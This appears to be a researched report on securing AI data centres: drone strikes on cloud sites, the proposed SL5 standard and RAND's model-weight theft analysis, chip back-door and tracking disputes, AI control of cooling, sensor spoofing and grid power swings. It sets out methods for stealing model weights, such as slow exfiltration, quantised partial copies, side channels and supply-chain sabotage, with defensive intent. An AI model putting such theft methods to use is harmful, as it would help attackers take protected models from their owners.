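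The strikes appear to have had little effect on leading AI development so far. The Council on Foreign Relations expects almost no effect on the global AI race because Russia is well behind. Sberbank, Yandex's main domestic rival, estimates the gap at six to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university estimates it at as much as three to five years. No leading American or Chinese AI developer has reported losing a training cluster in any of these strikes.

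### Screens, sensors and bunkers

Keeping copies of data in distant places has worked better than any other defence in these cases. MiroHost kept most of its customers online, and Yandex says customers who used its backup tools lost no data. The Week's *Data centers* cites the view that duplicating data is also the cheapest protection. Large cloud companies already offer to spread a customer's work over several regions, but Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that many customers decline because of the cost and technical difficulty.

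Some customers cannot keep a copy of their data abroad because the data must stay inside a particular country. Others may have a safe copy abroad but be unable to reach it. The Atlantic Council (2026) points out that when Ukraine moved government systems to foreign clouds in 2022, it protected them from Russian missiles but came to depend entirely on network connections that Russia could attack. In October, Iran's security chief named both undersea cables and data centres as targets if the fighting resumed.

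Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, suggests putting protective screens around generators and ventilation equipment. Much of this equipment is outdoors and visible to satellites, according to the Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud AI becomes target*. Screens might have helped most in Bahrain, where the drone missed the building but still cut its power. They would have done less in Sasovo, where satellite images show damage and signs of fire on the roof. No operator has published a test of such screens against a real strike, so their value for data centres remains unproven. T-invariant's specialists thought liquid cooling would protect better against smoke than cooling with outside air, but Yandex had only begun to introduce it in the summer.

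Judge also suggests nets or screens to block the view of reconnaissance drones. These may hide the exact position of a generator, but they cannot hide a building the size of a data centre. Yandex had blurred its cloud sites on its own maps by the day of the first strike, but this evidently did not conceal them from Ukraine.

More elaborate systems combine radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect approaching drones. They do not stop the drone, but the warning could give staff time to reach a shelter, and perhaps to close the air intakes or start moving traffic to another site. Some newer drones send no radio control signals, so the radio sensors would miss them.

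Olshansky doubts that any fire-suppression system could cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone. He says real protection would require putting the data centre deep underground, which he considers hardly realistic. Ukraine's government is nevertheless moving some digital infrastructure below ground. Building underground makes more sense for a few essential state systems than for a large AI campus, which would need an enormous excavation. Some cooling equipment would also remain exposed, because the chips' heat must be released at the surface.

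### Who may shoot, and who should pay

Aviation law generally prohibits jamming or shooting down a drone without official permission. In the United States, private data-centre owners may not destroy drones even over their own property. The rule protects other aircraft and radio users, but it leaves owners dependent on the authorities for the only defence that stops an attack. Jamming would also fail against some drones, for the same reason that radio sensors miss them.

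Public air defence cannot guarantee a data centre's safety either. According to the regional governor, cited in Fakti.bg's *Yandex data center in Kaluga hit by drone strike*, Russian forces shot down 26 drones over Kaluga and nearby districts around the time of the strike there. At least one drone got through. The UAE counted more than 540 drones and 165 ballistic missiles in the first days of Iran's attacks. During attacks on that scale, missile batteries protecting a data centre are not available for an airport or a power station.

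One proposal is to classify data centres as critical infrastructure. The Atlantic Council writes that doing so in Ukraine would give cloud systems priority in air defence and energy supply, and access to international money for rebuilding. Ukraine would not have more missile batteries as a result, so the government would still have to decide what to leave less protected.

Russian politicians have taken a harder line towards owners. Alexei Zhuravlev, deputy chairman of the parliamentary defence committee, said after the Sasovo strike that owners should protect their own sites from drones. In August President Putin had given the state the power to take control of critically important infrastructure that it judged poorly protected, so an owner could lose control of a site for failing to stop a military attack.

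CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* argues the opposite, that technology companies can move data and hire guards but have no armies or air defences. This makes good sense, especially where the law forbids companies to shoot down drones. But companies also choose where to build, and some went to the Gulf for subsidies and cheap energy. If taxpayers then fund their air defence, companies have less reason to choose safer places. It would be reasonable for owners to pay for copies of data, screens and sensors, and for the state to handle interception, perhaps charging sites that need unusual protection.

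Protecting data centres is also a concern far from any war. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* notes that local police would probably be the first to respond to an attack on an American data centre, and that they may know little about the site. It calls for the industry to help them plan and train.

Customers bear part of the cost whatever governments decide. Yandex waived its cloud charges until the end of October, but it also amended its user agreement to exclude liability for drone attacks. AWS suspended billing in the affected regions and, according to Centrum.cz, had issued $150 million in credits by the end of April.

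## A standard for data centres that face state attackers

A state that wants to copy an AI model would try to do so unnoticed and without damaging the data centre, and the owner might not discover the theft for years. To resist such attempts, the March 2026 draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of the five levels that RAND defined in 2024. No company has announced a data centre that meets these requirements, so the standard as a whole counts as "proposed", although governments have used many of its parts for decades.

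### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These range from guessing passwords and attacking outdated software to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have used the great majority of these methods against real targets, though not necessarily against AI companies.

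The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to succeed in a single operation by each of five classes of attacker. Eight methods got the lowest score for the three weaker classes but a higher one for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight. The experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. Many with a national security background said that most top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

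Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes the protections of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Outside security tests, weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct copying of weights by staff, two independent layers of defence |
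| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

A layer counts as independent only if it is expected to hold after all the others have failed. RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent software security does little to stop a technician from walking out with a disk.

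RAND expects systems at SL1 to SL4 to "likely" stop the attackers each level is designed for. For SL5, it says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those attackers, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve.

### Starting with what takes longest

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the standard with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies. The standard assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by a state's existing spying infrastructure. It is mainly intended for a company whose AI can almost do AI research by itself. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep the model on a network that no customer can reach.

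The standard consists of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many entries in the catalogue contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. SC-29, for example, requires diverse technologies for certain components but doesn't name the components. Thiergart and colleagues name the encryption devices between buildings, and require at least two from different suppliers. A company that already follows SP 800-53 can see from these additions what it would have to change.

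NIST (2026) is preparing its own additions for AI systems. A January outline for predictive AI assumes that a breach would have only a moderate impact, which is too low for a company protecting its most capable model. Guo and Tomlinson note that the US government's AI Action Plan calls for new standards for high-security AI data centres, but their draft leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to later work.

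The first version of the SL5 standard covers those three subjects because they take years to arrange. A company cannot shield a building or add a security feature to a finished chip as quickly as it can change its password rules. The Task Force wants companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Later versions will add many more ordinary controls, starting from the US Defense Department's requirements for classified cloud systems.

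### An enclave for the weights

The standard describes an SL5 network that has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Researchers use it to write code and run experiments, and it can link several sites. It contains inner networks called weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and the computers that need direct access to them, such as those used for training.

An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and try out code there interactively, which is how AI researchers usually work. The GPUs check the signatures themselves, so an intruder who takes over a server still cannot run an unapproved program on them. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group.

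Despite the signatures, an attacker might combine several approved operations in a way that leaks data. The firmware could prevent this by checking that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, the company could merge operations into larger units and verify that these units leak nothing, alone or in combination. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips lack such protection, and they are unsure whether either method would work for ordinary training.

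### Limiting how fast data can leave

If an attacker gets into an enclave unnoticed, the last barrier is a hardware limit on how much data can leave each second. This limit works even if nobody detects the theft.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes. At eight bits per byte, that is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, a thief needs

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹¹ = 160 seconds.

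If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, the thief needs

2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

The defenders then have three weeks to notice the theft instead of less than three minutes. The thief would need the entire allowance throughout, so the company's own results would stop coming out. Taking only half would be less conspicuous but would double the time.

Twenty-three days is still not long for an attacker who can stay hidden for years, and the attacker may not need all two terabytes. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight. If the original uses 16, the attacker has to steal only 500 gigabytes, which takes less than six days. Many models consist of specialised parts, and RAND thinks even a quarter of such a model might give an attacker dangerous capabilities. At four bits per weight, an attacker could steal that quarter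 in a day and a half. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size.

Its suggested limits are also much stricter than one megabyte a second. At SL4, all continuous connections together may send out about 5% of the weights' size per year. For the two-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about three kilobytes a second, so sending out a full copy of the weights would take 20 years. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form, and several people have to approve each transfer. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure and let each company choose one to suit its models and the threats it expects.

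Three kilobytes a second is about 500 English words. That may be enough for a team of researchers who read text, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. The standard suggests reducing traffic by summarising results inside the enclave, or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves.

Small allowances can add up. One of RAND's own SL3 examples allows 50 researchers one gigabyte a month each. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes in a year, which is more than the size of a four-bit copy of the two-terabyte model. But for the same kind of access, RAND recommends a total of less than 1% of the weights per year, which would be 20 gigabytes here.

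### What the limit does not stop

**Ideas** are much smaller than weights. RAND notes that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture and leave with it. A later RAND study examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A description of a cheaper way to train a model might fit on a few pages, so protecting it depends on vetting staff and restricting who learns about it.

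An attacker can also get smaller models past the limit on outgoing data. At one megabyte a second, copying out a 20-gigabyte model takes less than six hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the protected model is much larger than the results the company needs to send out. This defence would weaken if small models became more capable.

Physical drives bypass the limit, and a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The standard requires companies to use encrypted drives for transfers above the limit, so guards cannot forbid all drives and must distinguish approved ones from stolen ones.

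A thief can also collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them, since answers are meant to leave the enclave. A limit on outgoing data does not stop an air attack or sabotage by someone who sends in altered data.

### Two encryptors and shielded rooms

Traffic between sites on the SL5 network passes through two encryption devices. The second encrypts the output of the first, so a spy who can break only one device still cannot read the data. If a spy had a one-in-ten chance of breaking each device, and the devices' flaws were unrelated, the chance of breaking both would be one in a hundred.

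The standard therefore requires the two devices to come from different manufacturers, a principle that the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the "Rule of Two". But devices from different manufacturers may still use the same chip or software library, and a flaw in that shared component could defeat both.

Cables carrying traffic from an enclave must also run in hardened, alarmed conduits outside the secure area. Government rules normally require this only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues remain unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand the most capable states, even with several encryptors.

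TEMPEST is the American name for protection against side-channel attacks that use a computer's radio emissions or power draw. Secure rooms need continuous shielding and filtered power. All their equipment must be wired, and they may have windows only where safety rules require them. The racks that process protected models need a further shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

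This may be more than a data centre needs. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how feasible such side-channel attacks were, and Thiergart and colleagues list the required strength of the rack shielding as an open question. But the rooms are one of the hardest parts to improve later, which is a reason to answer that question before construction starts.

### Chips, staff and suppliers

The standard requires each GPU to block the host server from accessing its memory. The GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts the results before they leave the chip. The links between GPUs must also be encrypted, and the chips must detect physical tampering.

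Current products don't meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Chip makers need years to add the missing protections, so buyers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

A company would divide its employees into five groups according to what they can access. All complete a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the two highest groups also have interviews. The company repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest group and every 13 months for the highest. Only members of the highest group may enter secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

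Private employers cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. California and Illinois also restrict how closely employers may monitor staff. It is unsettled how a company should screen foreign citizens to the same standard.

The company keeps an inventory of its hardware suppliers and requires them to pass its security terms on to subcontractors. It inspects critical parts, for example by X-ray, and tests a sample of GPUs to check that they reject unsigned firmware.

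Sampling can easily miss sabotage. If somebody altered ten GPUs in a delivery of 10,000 and the buyer tested 100 at random, the sample would include an altered one only about 10% of the time. Even then, the test might not reveal the change.

Data centre buildings also depend on foreign parts. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, China makes most of the generators, transformers and other critical components, and could delay replacements after an attack. IAPS recommends that the US Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage buying such components from China.

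### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Inspection can reveal a swapped part, but the buyer still has to trust whoever designed the chip. In 2025 China raised this concern about the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits.

On 31 July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, meaning hidden functions that allow unauthorised access. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

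Nvidia denied the allegation. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote the following week that its chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that Nvidia should never add them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them too. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

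Nobody has since published evidence of a back door in the H20. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation was useful to it whether or not it was true. But the general concern is reasonable, because a modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors and a secret design, and its maker can change its firmware later. Nvidia cannot prove to an outsider that nothing is hidden in its GPUs, just as a Chinese transformer maker cannot prove this about its transformers to an American data centre operator.

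### Checking where a chip is

Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act, the tracking proposal behind the dispute, in May 2025 to stop AI chip smuggling. Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers often use a shell company to import chips legally into a third country, such as Malaysia, then relabel them and send them to China. The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months.

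A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the answer, which the chip signs with a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. If the server is near Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Beijing could not pass as a local one, because the round trip would take more than 40 milliseconds.

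Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, so it counts as "shown in a laboratory". It fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from the permitted country. A chip that stays offline doesn't answer, which may raise suspicion, but the authorities still can't tell where it went.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements unproven and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, the opposite. Foster says they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The company has also called smuggling insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

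Nvidia itself has since undermined the claim that tracking is unworkable. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

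Reber's objection is harder to dismiss, though it applies more to remote control than to location checks. In a location check the chip signs a message, which doesn't let anyone access its memory or switch it off. But foreign buyers still have to trust the maker's claim that the checking software does nothing else, and any added software can contain mistakes.

The Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. A House committee had approved it in March, and the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a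 century.

The Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Infobae reports that companies could comply through inspections or sworn statements instead of signals from the chip.

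The Act would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. That would be much closer to what China complained about in 2025. An attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to stop chips around the world, including those in American data centres.

### RAND's design for running finished models

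The SL5 standard is meant to protect a whole research organisation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) deals with the smaller problem of protecting a data centre that only runs trained models.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back, so an intruder on the receiving side cannot reverse the flow by changing software. A service has to receive questions and send answers, so it needs a link for each. Weights could still leak slowly through the outgoing link, so the facility also needs to limit how much data leaves.

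RAND also wants formal verification of the most important parts, including the rules for passing data between the separated areas. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. The proof does not catch errors in the specification or show that the factory built what the engineers designed. Formal verification is also practical only for simple designs, which is one reason to leave out unnecessary features.

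Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) describe a similar method in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They listed the steps that an AI data centre has to perform, then removed as many steps and features as they could. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking and few people on site, and its users must accept that the service may be slow or intermittent. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, which is the approach that Thiergart and colleagues take.

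| | SL5 standard | RAND's inference design |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Software | Changes, with tests and signatures | Fixed |
| Main barrier | Enclaves and a limit on outgoing data | Separated parts and one-way links |
| Main way of gaining confidence | An established catalogue of controls | Mathematical proof for critical parts |
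| Readiness | 2028 or 2029 | Construction possible now, according to RAND |

RAND now claims that such a facility is possible, though in 2024 it judged that nobody could achieve SL5. The difference is that the new design omits much of what an ordinary AI service needs, including frequent software changes and open connections. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

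For those uses, the simpler design looks stronger because it gives an attacker much less to exploit. But if the site where the model is trained has weaker protection, a spy can steal the weights there before they reach the secure building.

### Cost, speed and help from the state

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate what SL5 would cost. Some of RAND's experts thought that SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. On either view, spending extra on SL5 would add little protection.

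To ease the burden, the Task Force proposes that a company prepare the buildings, chips and vetting now, but accept the restrictions on daily work only once a model requires them. This postpones the loss of productivity, but the company must still pay for construction up front, perhaps for protection it never uses.

The standard would slow research down. Many popular tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights, which RAND's rules forbid from SL3 upwards. Training one model at several sites would be harder still, because the standard does not allow direct network links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that such training may be impossible under their rules and invite evidence that would let them change the requirement.

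They also allow quick experiments in the outer network, where code does not have to pass the full review. RAND adds that researchers could do much of their work through restricted interfaces that return results but never the weights. Its experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. A trial with a real research team would resolve more of this disagreement than further interviews would.

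The objection that SL5's proponents dispute least is that it needs state help. RAND expects that SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. Governments can check people against records that employers never see. The NSA also certifies stronger encryption devices than the standard requires, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

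A government could also inspect the finished site. Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because the company would be judging its own work after paying for it.

### What developers say they have reached

No leading developer has publicly claimed to have reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the best current practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5. According to the 2025 report covered by TIME, neither existing data centres nor AI companies could prevent a state from stealing weights.

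In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including preliminary limits on outgoing data, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This aim is closer to SL3 than to SL5. Anthropic also has a goal of protecting weights against the kinds of attackers in RAND's report, partly through encrypted processing on servers that can be verified as trustworthy, but it does not claim to have achieved that level of protection.

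OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief appear in the standard's acknowledgements, but Thiergart and colleagues say this does not imply endorsement. Even if a developer claimed to meet the standard, outsiders would find it hard to verify, because RAND advises companies at SL4 and above to keep important details of their defences secret.

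## Letting AI run cooling and power in data centres

A data centre's GPUs depend on the operational technology (OT) that runs its power and cooling. In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling at several of its data centres. Other software, not all of it AI, now adjusts how much power large AI clusters draw. A mistake in these systems, or an attack on them, can stop a cluster even if nobody has broken into a server.

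### From recommendations to control

Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system in 2016 that learned how to adjust fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. It only made recommendations, and staff decided whether to follow them. DeepMind claimed the system cut the cooling bill by 40%.

Staff learned from the system that, for example, spreading the work over more cooling machines could save energy. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had to put too much effort into carrying out its recommendations. Google therefore let the system act by itself. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) quotes a description of it as the first autonomous industrial control system on this scale.

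Over nine months, the gain in cooling efficiency over pre-AI performance grew from 12% to about 30%. In winter, for instance, the system used the cold weather to produce colder water than usual. Google restricted what the system could do, giving up some savings for safety. Google reported these figures for its own buildings, so another operator might save more or less.

It is unclear how many operators have followed Google. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote that makers of OT equipment increasingly build AI into their devices, and that some local controllers run small models to spot anomalies or balance loads, but this does not show how many data centres let AI choose their cooling settings, or what they save. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data centre with about 83,000 GPUs,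 where software adjusts the GPUs' power using fixed rules rather than AI.

### One control cycle

Google's system repeated these steps every five minutes:

1. Thousands of sensors sent readings from the cooling system to the AI, which ran in Google's cloud.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discarded actions that it was unsure about or that would break the operators' limits. From the rest, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
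4. The local control system at the data centre checked the chosen action against its own limits.
5. If the action passed, the local system carried it out.

Suppose the operators allow air of up to 27°C to enter the servers, and the AI compares three settings. It predicts that the first would use 900 kilowatts and produce air at 23°C, the second 800 kilowatts and 26°C, and the third 700 kilowatts and 29°C. It chooses the second, because the third would exceed the temperature limit.

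Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but explain only some of them, so the right-hand column below is partly inferred from how each one works.

| Safeguard | Failure it covers |
|---|---|
| Discarding actions with uncertain results | Conditions unlike those the AI learned from |
| Checking each action in the cloud and again on site | A bad choice by the AI, or a command that changed on the way |
| Monitoring the limits continuously | An action that passed the checks but turned out worse than predicted |
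| Switching automatically to a neutral state | A broken limit that nobody reacts to in time |
| Making that switch smoothly | Sudden changes that strain the equipment |
| Keeping the cloud and the site in constant contact | A lost connection that leaves old commands in force |
| Keeping ordinary automatic rules as a backup | An AI that is unavailable or no longer trusted |
| Letting staff override the AI at any time | A problem that the software does not recognise |

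The ordinary rules are especially valuable because they work even if the AI's predictions are completely wrong. But both layers of checking depend on accurate information about the cooling system.

### Why seconds matter

A simple calculation shows how quickly a modern rack can overheat. Suppose it draws 120 kilowatts, all of which becomes heat, and its cooling loop holds 100 kilograms of water. Warming one kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,186 joules. If the loop stops losing heat while the rack keeps running, the water warms by 20 degrees in

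100 × 4,186 × 20 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 70 seconds.

This illustrative estimate assumes that the water keeps circulating, mixes evenly and absorbs all the heat, and that the rack stays at full power. In practice, the pipes and other metal would also absorb some heat, allowing a little more time. But if the pump stopped as well, the chips would overheat much sooner, because only the small amount of water next to them would absorb their heat.

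The water in this example would warm by 86 degrees in the five minutes between two of the AI's decisions. A system that decides this often can choose efficient settings, but faster local equipment has to deal with a failure. GPUs also slow down when they get too hot, which protects the chips but delays the work.

The margin will shrink as racks become more powerful. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes upcoming standards for one-megawatt power units beside the racks. A rack drawing one megawatt would warm the same water by 20 degrees in about eight seconds.

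### False sensor data

In the example with three settings, suppose the sensor readings and the AI's predictions are both 3°C too low. The cheapest setting now appears to give 26°C, so the AI chooses it, and the servers receive air at 29°C. The local check would not catch the error if it used the same sensors.

An attacker can falsify temperature readings. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Claroty demonstrated this on a refrigeration controller made by the Danish company Danfoss. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*, a compromised controller could switch off the cooling while reporting false temperatures. The demonstration counts as "shown in a laboratory". The false readings would have misled staff, and an AI that relied on the same controller would have received them too.

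Sensors can also be wrong without an attack. Ardestani and colleagues found that the meters in Meta's rack power supplies consistently read too high, probably in part because their design is conservative. A controller that relied on them would have slowed the GPUs unnecessarily. Meta discovered the error by comparing the meters with an oscilloscope and with separate sensors that measured several racks together, and then corrected the readings. An independent sensor can also expose a reading that an attacker has falsified, provided the attacker does not control both sensors.

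### A hijacked controller

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets and set them to defrost. Refrigerators and freezers heated up to 50°C for around six hours, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers hit French supermarkets in attack disabling fridges*. Staff had to throw away fresh and frozen food, and Paris prosecutors said the attack had also caused fires.

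ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* quotes a store manager who thought the attack had begun at about 11 pm. Nobody noticed until 4 am, when a delivery driver saw that the stock room was flooded because the heat had set off the sprinklers. The chief executive of the Intermarché chain estimated the losses at tens of millions of euros nationwide.

Reports differ on how many stores the cyberattack affected. Infosecurity Magazine gives 150 for Intermarché, while Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) gives at least 300, including the related chain Netto. Danfoss said most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony* (2026) reports that investigators were also looking at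 equipment from Copeland and Dixell.

Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* reports that the authorities had not identified the attackers or determined how they got in. Claroty had disclosed several flaws in a Danfoss controller two months earlier, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used them. A scan on 19 August still found 3,726 of these controllers on the public internet.

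The French supermarket attack counts as "seen in the field", although it involved ordinary controllers rather than AI. The attackers only needed to misuse a normal function, unlike the drones that physically damaged AWS's cooling. A similar attack on a data centre could bypass Google's second layer of checking, because that layer runs in the local control system. A separate thermostat that cut off the heating at a fixed temperature would have limited the damage, as long as the attackers could not change its setting remotely. Safety-rated stops on robots follow the same principle.

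### A controller that pursues its target badly

A controller can also cause harm while working exactly as designed. No public report appears to describe an AI cooling system doing this. The closest documented example comes from Meta's power management, which uses fixed rules.

When part of the electrical system nears its limit, software can lower the power of some GPUs, which slows them. But in a large training job, all the GPUs have to wait for the slowest one, so slowing a few slows the whole job. Suppose the software needs to cut 100 kilowatts from a job with 1,000 GPUs. It could take 100 watts from each GPU, or 500 watts from each of 200 GPUs. Both meet the target, but the second leaves 800 GPUs waiting for 200 that have lost about half their power.

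Ardestani and colleagues therefore found it ineffective to let each GPU or rack manage its own power. Meta's program, Dimmer, gradually lowers power across all the racks on the overloaded equipment when demand approaches 97% of the limit, taking into account the size of each job. Dimmer averages its measurements over seven seconds to avoid reacting to brief peaks. This delay is safe because Meta's main switchboards can carry a 20% overload for about 45 seconds before they cut out.

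An AI that controls cooling could make a comparable mistake. If its only goal is to save energy within the temperature limits, it may keep the water as warm as the limits allow. In the earlier example, using ten of the 20 degrees of margin would cut the time before overheating from 70 seconds to 35. No alarm would sound, because the temperature would still be within its limit. Operators could prevent this by also setting a minimum time that the system must be able to run without cooling.

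### Why training makes power demand swing

When thousands of GPUs train a model together, they calculate for a while, pause to exchange results, and then calculate again. A GPU draws much less power during the exchange. Jensen and colleagues report that the power draw of an Nvidia H100 falls by 80% almost instantly. They estimate that a job with 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts while exchanging results. These drops happen every few seconds, and saving a checkpoint or recovering from a fault can cause more.

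Power stations cannot follow such changes. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so it would take 1.4 to 2.8 minutes to make up a difference of 28 megawatts. A large grid can spread the adjustment across many generators, but the sites are growing. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts and notes that two-gigawatt sites are already partly in operation. If one job used an entire two-gigawatt site, an 80% drop would remove 1.6 gigawatts of demand.

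Even small swings in power demand can damage a generator if they come at the wrong frequency. A generator's shaft twists slightly under load and has natural frequencies at which it twists back and forth most easily. If demand swings at one of these frequencies, the twisting can build up until it wears out the shaft.

Zhang and Rose (2026) give an example in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT. Suppose a shaft can withstand continuous variations of 10% of its normal torque, and variations at its natural frequency become ten times stronger. The power at the generator can then vary by only 10% ÷ 10 = 1%, or one megawatt for a 100-megawatt generator.

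### What grid operators have measured

Zhang and Rose list several oscillations observed on real grids, including one in Texas between July and October 2024 that repeated 23 times a second. They do not attribute every case to AI training.

*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) studied a 100-megawatt data centre in the area of Dominion Energy, an American electricity company. In July 2025 its demand swung by 10 to 15 megawatts about every 2.5 seconds. Operators noticed the swings after losing a nearby power line and at first thought the grid was becoming unstable. Longer records showed that the swings were part of normal operation and had been present before the line failed. Their rhythm also changed several times over about a year, which makes it hard to design protection around a single pattern.

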